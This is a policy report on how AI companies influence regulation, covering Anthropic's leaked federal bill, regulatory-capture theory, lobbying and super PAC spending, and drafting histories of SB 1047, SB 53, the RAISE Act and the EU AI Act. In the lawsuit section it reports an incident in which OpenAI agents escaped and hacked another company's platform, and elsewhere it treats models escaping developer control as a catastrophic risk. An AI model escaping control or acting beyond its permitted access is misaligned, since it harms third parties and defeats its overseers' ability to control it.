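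The draft required very little of evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department and could certify their own qualifications. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on their findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. No one would license evaluators, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Anthropic had described the same danger in June and proposed ways to prevent it.

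The Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge for an order, and it would need a detailed case of its own, separate from any evaluator's findings. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

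Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, objected that Anthropic's draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a suspect model available. Under that draft, the model would stay in use while the two sides argued. The House's FRONTIER Act would suspend the model first and hold a hearing afterwards.

Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It would override most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and probably also the evaluation duty that Anthropic was supporting in Massachusetts. Hashim adds that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

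The draft departs most clearly from the framework here. In June, Anthropic said that Congress should not preempt state law unless federal rules met or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". A bill with self-certified evaluators does not meet that condition. The conflict over blocking is smaller because the framework listed enforcement through the courts as one option, though it paired that option with fast-tracked lawsuits, or provisional orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

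The draft did improve on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle containment failures and the risks of AI that automates AI research.

### Anthropic's answer to its critics

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement and objects to each part. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework in bill form, and that the text left out some things Anthropic would eventually like in law. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut a model down.

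Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compared it to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. But Mowshowitz points out that officials can get a temporary order from a judge in a workplace emergency without first notifying the employer. The comparison therefore supports a faster power than the one Anthropic drafted. Mowshowitz also argues that a catastrophic AI failure may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards.

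The export controls on Fable in June gave Anthropic good reason to fear arbitrary action. But the FRONTIER Act's time limits and quick hearings deal with that problem without making officials wait for a court.

Critics and the company also disagree about how the draft would affect the government's existing powers. Stanciuc reports that it would bar any agency or official outside the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If Stanciuc's reading is right, the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because export controls are the tool the government used in June.

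On December 7, Amodei said he had not read the draft bill himself and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He also acknowledged mistakes in the process. His account fits poorly with the October statement that the bill represented Anthropic's framework. Congressional offices received a weaker proposal than the one the company had published, and the public learned of it through a leak.

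### Do the duties protect companies that already meet them?

Anthropic said in its endorsement that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The law therefore added little to Anthropic's costs, but a competitor without those practices would have to develop them. When Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, the magazine Reason argued on similar grounds that Anthropic would face less competition if the moratorium failed. In a leaked text described in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, the Trump administration likewise blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

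Size thresholds address much of this concern because they exempt startups from the heavier duties. Even a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold can afford to comply. If it spent $5 million a year on reports, lawyers and evaluators, that would be about 1 percent of its revenue.

The thresholds leave two problems. First, revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing is exempt from the heavier state duties, however capable its models are. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover it. Second, the thresholds do not change what the rules require. CSIS found that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. A new company with a different and perhaps better approach to safety would still have to describe it in the form the older companies chose.

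The split over Massachusetts is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that large developers support such rules to keep out newcomers. OpenAI and Google also publish safety frameworks and can easily afford evaluators, so keeping out newcomers would protect them as much as Anthropic, yet they opposed the rule. Anthropic may still expect an advantage over those two companies because it markets itself as the careful developer. But a rule that burdens careless companies more than careful ones is working as its supporters intend, provided that the evaluations reduce risk. If the evaluations turn out to be only paperwork, their main effect will be a competitive advantage for Anthropic.

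### Where safety groups want more

Encode sided with Anthropic in Massachusetts and against it in Washington within about two months. The safety groups want evaluators, as Anthropic does, but they also want a government that can act on what evaluators find. Many of them now consider the FRONTIER Act the minimum. Bores was among those who publicly criticized Anthropic's draft.

They also want rules that officials can tighten without a new act of Congress. Anthropic's draft gave the Commerce Department no power to decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, said that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time". In 2025, Anthropic had similarly asked for regulators to have the power to update SB 53's requirements.

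Some critics would lower the level of harm that triggers government action. Cimino defended the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion by saying they were California's, but said it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz argues that the balance of power has changed since legislators chose those numbers, because incidents such as the one at Hugging Face now show what smaller failures look like.

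Others want to bring back the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, renewed the call for a federal version in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the technology. LaCasse notes that neither of the two AI bills California's governor signed that month contained such a requirement. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and will bar unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. The registry does not have to open until January 1, 2029, so companies in Illinois will be hiring auditors well before California has a list of them.

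## The case against letting companies draft their own rules

Some consumer groups and scientists object to AI companies drafting legislation at all, whereas most critics of Anthropic's leaked bill objected to its content. These groups and scientists want developers to answer lawmakers' questions, hand over test results and testify in public, but not to choose the rules. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) argue that corporate lobbyists have "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. They count 82 percent of federal lobbying activity on AI in 2025 as corporate. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency.

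Labor groups and state legislators have opposed some of the same bills, but they may have objected to the terms regardless of who wrote them.

### How an industry acquires its regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Only the state can lawfully compel people, so it can give an industry things that no company could get alone. Stigler listed four: cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing. He expected an industry to prefer limits on new competitors over cash subsidies, because new companies would soon take a share of any subsidy. He noted that the federal airline regulator had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938.

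Stigler's main statistical example was trucking. By the early 1930s, every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He found tighter limits in states where the average rail haul was short and trucks therefore threatened the railroads most. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were better. Together, the three factors explained about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks. The link with road quality could have an innocent explanation, because states may have been protecting weak roads. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the rule in Texas and Louisiana that let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more.

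Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but later writers built the theory of capture on his article. Stigler also told researchers to infer a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014) reject that method in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for a winner will almost always find one.

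Carpenter and Moss require anyone who alleges capture to define the public interest in a way that others could show to be mistaken, and then to show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are more common.

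They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, an industry has made a rule worse, but the public is still better off than with no rule. In strong capture, the public would gain if the government abolished the rule or replaced both the rule and the agency. People who find capture often immediately recommend deregulation, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

An industry can also capture honest officials who want to protect the public. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, an article on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, explains that companies can do this by dominating the information that reaches regulators. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models an extreme case, in which an agency can learn about its subject only by watching how the company regulates itself. Frontier AI is close to this case because developers run many of the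 tests themselves.

### What 17 interviews found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asked AI policy experts how companies influence US rules. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and think tank employees in the United States and Europe. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. These are the channels they named most often:

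| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Examples the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose a race with China; publishing voluntary policies that become the starting point for laws |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs or supplying computing power they cannot afford |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data; sharing only flattering examples |
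| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives or to "builders" |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles; co-hosting media events |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none, whereas Stigler had worried about rules that protect established firms. The former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics.

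Interviews are useful here because most dinners and private meetings leave no public record, but interviews cannot establish that a particular dinner changed a particular clause. The interviewers also showed each expert a list of possible channels and asked which ones mattered, so the list probably affected the answers. The sample was small and not random. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, so a channel that 15 experts named does not necessarily change more laws than one that seven named.

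The findings are also dated. Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important channel, but that was well before AI industry groups spent money on the 2026 congressional elections. No American law on frontier AI was in force at the time, so the experts could say little about enforcement.

Two later studies used documents instead. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments contained less technical material than other people's, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming agencies with it. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often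 as businesses did.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. The word "alone" matters because a company with private access to officials has less need to persuade them in a public comment. The study also counted citations without measuring whether agencies followed the advice.

Birhane and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion from news coverage. They listed 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 articles about the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. In the most common kinds, companies tried to control the public story, for example by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, or they evaded existing laws or disputed what those laws meant. These counts show which tactics journalists reported, but not how often the tactics worked. Also,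 a company that breaks a privacy law has not captured it in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the law has not changed.

### The charge that safety rules shut out rivals

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture at the expense of startups. On this view, companies that ask for safety rules are capturing the government.

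*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know little about AI turn for help to the dominant companies, which know more but have interests of their own. Sacks and his allies share this concern and want fewer rules, while consumer groups want to keep the rules but reduce the companies' part in writing them.

Stigler's theory supports the charge best where a rule controls who may enter the market. The licensing system OpenAI called for in 2023 could have done that, because new developers would have needed government permission. None of the three state frontier laws requires such permission. Technology companies also seek barriers to entry less often than the charge implies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because special interests could sway it, but concedes that technology companies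 have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also doubted that companies use AI policy against competitors, and only three discussed it. One thought developers had no reason to do so because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true. Another, an economist, said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model can cost a billion dollars. The former congressional staffer made a more modest charge, that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money catching up.

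A useful rule can still hurt small companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford the trials that prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed after Congress tightened financial rules in 2010. Neither example proves that large companies wanted the rules because they hurt small ones, or that the public would be better off without the rules.

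### Applying the test to two clauses

The preemption clause in Anthropic's leaked bill is a good test case because nobody disputes who wrote it. Anthropic had also said that Congress should override state law only if federal rules at least match the strongest measures in the company's June framework. The bill did not meet that standard, so by Anthropic's own criterion, enacting the clause would have moved policy away from the public interest and toward developers.

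Anthropic wrote the text and gave it to congressional offices. Its intent is less clear, because its executives later blamed imprecise wording and a team that had exceeded its task. Careless drafting would not be capture, but knowingly offering Congress a weaker bill than the public one could be an attempt at it. It would be only an attempt because the clause has not become law. Someone who thinks one weak national rule is better for the public than several strong state rules would reject the standard, and therefore the accusation.

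The audit mandate in Illinois's SB 315 is a clearer case. No state had previously required outsiders to check a developer's safety claims. If the public interest requires such checks, and requires that the outsiders be free to report bad news, then the mandate moved policy toward the public interest. It also gave developers a new expense, so it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that policy shift toward the industry.

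The auditors depend on the developers who pay them, which is a flaw but does not by itself prove capture. If dated drafts showed that companies had persuaded legislators to remove a stronger clause on auditors' independence, Illinois would be a case of weak capture, because a poor audit rule may still be better than none.

A different burden of proof could change these answers. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* proposes that people should presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated companies propose. The proposal concerns agencies, but if it also applied to legislatures, defenders of California's SB 53 would have to rebut the presumption of capture, because that law largely made existing company practice compulsory. Under this presumption, people will mistake some good rules for capture because companies suggested them,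 though Carpenter and Moss's test will miss some real cases.

Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one way to identify the public interest is to look at the statutes Congress has passed. By this test, an agency that departs from a statute to please an industry has moved away from the public interest. The test works less well for frontier AI, because companies are helping to write the statutes.

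### The lawsuit of November 12, 2026

Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI have also tried to bypass legislators. On November 12, the four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

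The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can seek a court order to stop a practice (an injunction), but not damages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

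Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs accept these warnings as true and argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. They point to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped and hacked another company's platform and OpenAI took days to discover it.

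The plaintiffs face several legal obstacles. To prove that a practice is "unlawful", they must show that it breaks another law, and no American statute expressly bans building a more capable model. "Unfair" is a looser standard, but California courts sometimes decline to rule on cases that would require a judge to set complex economic policy. Each plaintiff must also show that it lost money or property because of the practice, though California's Supreme Court has counted the staff time an advocacy group spent responding to a practice as such a loss. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case the next day, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

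The suit could also discourage the warnings about dangers that critics of company drafting want developers to give lawmakers. An executive whose public warning becomes evidence in court may say less next time.

The companies also face a lawsuit from the opposite direction. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on an antitrust case alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Both suits could succeed, because a court can order a slowdown that competitors aren't allowed to arrange among themselves.

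### Replies to the critics

Defenders of company involvement reply that companies have most of the relevant expertise. A legislator who writes a testing rule without asking the people who run the tests may require something useless or impossible. Reiss (2012) argues that close ties between an industry and its regulator can improve compliance and prevent unintended harm, and that only evidence can show when such ties serve the public. This is a good argument for consulting companies but a weaker one for letting them draft the rules, since an engineer can explain why a test would not work without writing the clause on penalties.

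Competing companies can expose one another's self-serving proposals, but only where they disagree. In the disputes over liability in Illinois and evaluators in Massachusetts, legislators heard both sides from people who understood the technology. But none of the companies gains from heavy penalties, so competition offers no protection against weak ones. The companies also act together through trade associations. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

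Companies' public support for regulation does not always match their private lobbying. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Some companies do ask for duties that would cost them money, such as the evaluations Anthropic supports, which is hard to explain as simple self-interest. But Anthropic's confidential bill was weaker than its published framework.

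### Using companies' knowledge without giving them the pen

Governments could hire more technical staff. Wei and colleagues recommend more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the federal testing body CAISI, and independent funding for universities and civil society groups. Public staff could check a company's claim that a test is impossible, and draft an alternative if the claim is wrong. Hiring them would probably help most, because it reduces governments' dependence on company information, which makes the other channels effective. It is also slow and expensive, since governments have to compete with AI companies for the same people. More expertise will not always produce stricter rules. The former congressional staffer said it sometimes makes the most extreme proposals less likely.

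Legislatures could also require sponsors to publish any text they receive from a company, along with the company's name and the date. California's bill analyses already name the outside group behind a bill, as they did for SB 53, but a wider rule would also cover amendments and confidential drafts. It would cost little and would supply some of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss's test requires. Companies could avoid it by making their suggestions orally, and most of the experts in the 2024 interviews doubted that transparency alone would do enough. But the rule would at least have let voters see Anthropic's bill without waiting for a leak.

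Limits on officials' job moves address a different problem, which is that officials may go easy on a future employer. Federal law already bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years and former House members for one. Wei and colleagues suggest stronger ethics rules and enforcement, and one of their interviewees said that government ethics offices often don't know enough about AI jobs to spot conflicts of interest. But long bans would discourage engineers from joining the government, which needs them to write its own rules. Barring former officials only from lobbying on rules they worked on would let them return to technical work in the industry.

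## Does company money and expertise change what is passed?

AI companies clearly have access to lawmakers, and this is easy to document, for example when a company pays for an aide's trip. It is harder to show a correlation, where a bill moves toward a company's position after the company asks. Demonstrating an effect requires good reason to think the bill would have come out differently without the company. For AI legislation, there is plenty of evidence of access and a fair amount of evidence of correlation. The closest case to a demonstrated effect is California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed.

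### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives these totals for the second quarter of 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
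| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of the year, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. OpenAI had its most expensive quarter so far.

Meta spent about three times as much on lobbying as Anthropic, but its lobbyists also worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy. Anthropic's total is also hard to interpret, because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its models in June and the company rushed to negotiate. Some of its spending that quarter probably went toward restoring access to its own products rather than shaping a law for the whole industry.

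The filings list the subjects a company raised and the offices it contacted. Companies do not have to disclose which side they took or how much they spent on each bill, so the filings don't show what Anthropic paid to influence a particular clause. They also leave out lobbying of state governments, which have passed all the American frontier laws so far. Trade associations file their own reports, and the totals generally exclude campaign money, grants to think tanks and advertising aimed at the public. In 2025, for example, the Meta-backed group American Edge paid for a seven-figure advertising campaign while Congress was debating the moratorium on state AI laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes one of the manufacturers in the group's ads, who warns against letting China "get the upper hand".

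The moratorium failed anyway, 99 to 1. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) gives much of the credit to advocacy groups that read the text closely. Senator Ted Cruz had tied the moratorium to broadband grants, so the groups could warn that states with AI laws might lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband program, not just of the $500 million meant for AI. When Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a weaker version, the groups pointed to a loophole that they said would take away her state's protections for children and artists, and she withdrew her support.

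Governors and state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, so the groups may deserve less credit than Axios gives them. But the episode shows that experts outside the companies can also change votes, and that companies can spend heavily and still lose.

### What the AI super PACs spent and won

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the writer Molly White's tracker (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The money came from two networks that often worked against each other.

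Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The network started in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election.

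*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it go toward elections. But if the gift pays for advocacy that other donors would otherwise have funded, those donors can put more of their money into campaigns.

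The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, was running for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total for both networks slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but it is hard to say what else it achieved. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and New York had already enacted the RAISE Act. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost, and Bores might have lost even if neither network had taken part.

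The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but were more cautious in the general election. Just before the vote, Sledge calculated from federal records that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Of that, $4.8 million supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

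Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. This is weak evidence that AI money hurts candidates, because Republicans without AI money lost too, in a year when Democrats won Senate races in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. Isolating the effect of the money would require comparing similar Republicans with and without it.

### Why a raw win rate misleads

Reports on the election often combine AI money with cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the combined total at $250 million, of which crypto groups spent about $170 million. Her most detailed figures are for Fairshake, the largest crypto network, and are useful here only as an example of how to read a win rate.

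A Fairshake spokesman said the network backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White divided the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates. Nearly all the favorites would have won without Fairshake, so we can learn very little about the effect of its money from those wins.

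White's tracker classes a race as competitive if independent forecasters rate it a toss-up or as leaning toward one party. In *Election results*, White puts money for the favorite in a likely or solid race into a separate category. This is better than counting all wins together, but it still does not measure the effect of the spending. Some of the 10 winners in competitive races would have won anyway, and a network may have narrowed the margin in a race its candidate lost.

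Leading the Future could also claim a high win rate by counting its safe seats, but it lost the competitive general election race it spent the most on, in South Carolina. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Altman may be right about elections but wrong about Congress. White attributes much of the crypto groups' power to lawmakers' fear of them, and election results won't show whether a member of Congress dropped an AI bill to avoid what happened to Bores. A defeat like the one in South Carolina probably reduces that fear, although a member who watched the New York primary could reasonably still worry.

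Campaign money can also buy attention. In a field experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group described the attendees as campaign donors in some requests, chosen at random, and as constituents in the rest. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for the donors. The random assignment makes this good evidence that money buys access, but the experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

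### From draft to law in California, New York and Europe

Drafting histories come closer to the question, because a researcher can compare what companies requested with what legislators did.

| Text | What companies wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No penalties before a disaster happens | Legislators limited them |
| SB 1047 | No new state agency for frontier models | Legislators deleted it |
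| SB 1047 | No law (OpenAI, Google and Meta) | The governor vetoed the bill |
| SB 53 | No mandatory outside audits | Legislators deleted the duty |
| SB 53 | Federal or European commitments accepted in place of state duties (OpenAI) | A narrower clause covers some federal standards |
| RAISE Act | Smaller fines and protection for smaller companies | Fines fell by 90 percent, and a revenue test now decides who is covered |
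| EU AI Act | A two-year pause in rules for high-risk uses | A delay of 12 to 16 months |
| EU AI Act | A two-year pause in rules for general-purpose models | No pause |

In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, to request amendments. It asked him to drop the planned Frontier Model Division and to focus enforcement on companies whose carelessness had led to a catastrophe, instead of letting the state punish poor safety practices in advance. In mid-August, legislators removed the division and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard. Wiener said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

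This is the best evidence of company influence in any of these cases. Anthropic's request was specific and came before the amendments, the amendments matched much of it, and Wiener, the bill's author, connected the two. Some doubt remains because academics and open-source developers had also criticized the bill, and Wiener had a reason to publicize Anthropic's part, which made the bill look workable to undecided colleagues.

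The veto is harder to attribute to companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, but so had several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Governor Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. The public documents do not show whether he believed this or wanted to keep the industry in California.

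**SB 53**, Wiener's next bill, was much milder from the start. He introduced it with whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power, then added disclosure requirements in July 2025, after an expert group appointed by Newsom published its recommendations. The experts favored outside assessment of developers' safety claims, but legislators deleted the audit requirement before the final votes. That change moved the bill away from the experts' advice and toward the industry's position, so pressure from companies is a more likely explanation than new technical evidence.

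Wiener also needed a signature from a governor who had vetoed his last bill. If companies helped cause that veto, they influenced SB 53 before anyone had written it, and comparing its drafts won't show most of the companies' influence.

OpenAI's request was less successful. The final law lets the state recognize certain federal standards for reporting incidents, but not the European code of practice.

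New York's RAISE Act changed most after the legislature had passed it. The June 2025 version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it defined large developers by how much they had spent on computing. In negotiations, Governor Hochul and legislators removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

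Companies had asked for some of these changes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Industry groups and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it more strongly. But Hochul had other reasons to copy California. Newsom had signed SB 53 in September, so she could use a text that had already passed. President Trump also threatened in December to sue states over AI laws, eight days before she acted.

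The final law also contains provisions that companies had little reason to want, such as a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and a state office that can write further rules. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November, and if it aimed to frighten Governor Hochul into a veto, it failed, because she signed the bill a month later.

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The pause would cover general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Commission publicly refused within days. But on November 19, it proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws.

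In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to delay the rules for most high-risk uses of AI from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. They also agreed to delay the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, had applied since August 2025 and stayed in force.

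The Commission reversed its position four months after the companies' letter, but it also had a practical reason to delay the high-risk rules. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's economy strongly influenced the Commission, had also called for a pause in those rules, and the US government was pressing the EU to loosen its technology laws. If the companies' influence had been decisive, the Commission might also have eased the rules on general-purpose models, as the same letter requested. The missing standards explain why it delayed only the high-risk rules.

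### Trips and closed meetings

In late May 2026, a dozen congressional aides spent three days in Austin, Texas, meeting executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the trip was paid for by the ITI Institute, an arm of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that lobbies for federal preemption. House rules generally stop organizations that employ lobbyists from paying for trips longer than about a day, but a nonprofit that employs none can pay for longer ones.

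The guests had power over AI legislation. They included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who help lead their party's AI task force. Four days after the guests returned, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws for three years. The trade association praised the draft.

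The timing of the trip looks bad, but it is also a reason to doubt that the trip changed the draft. The text was 269 pages long and Obernolte had been working on preemption for months, so most of it must have existed before anyone flew to Austin. The draft also required audits twice a year, although Shaw reports that the association and its members wanted voluntary safety standards.

The effect of such a trip would be easier to see in later versions. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, had much narrower preemption than the June draft, the opposite of what the hosts wanted. The hosts may still have gained something less visible, such as aides who call them first with technical questions about the next bill.

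In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized nine "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives spoke to senators without the public or the press. According to Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, the report that followed emphasized new funding for AI and included little about safeguards. They argue that the secrecy helped stall legislation, because neither the public nor journalists could understand the proposals or why they were urgent.

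Hickok and Rotenberg run an AI policy group that had asked Schumer to open the meetings, so they are not neutral observers. Labor and civil rights leaders also attended, and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The complaint about secrecy holds even if the forums changed nothing, because without a transcript nobody can check whether a claim an executive made at the forums reappeared in the report.

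### The Senate bill that stalled

The most direct accusation against a single company concerns a bill negotiated by Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* summarizes a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, whose unnamed sources said the three were at one point close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to have to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to stop a model.

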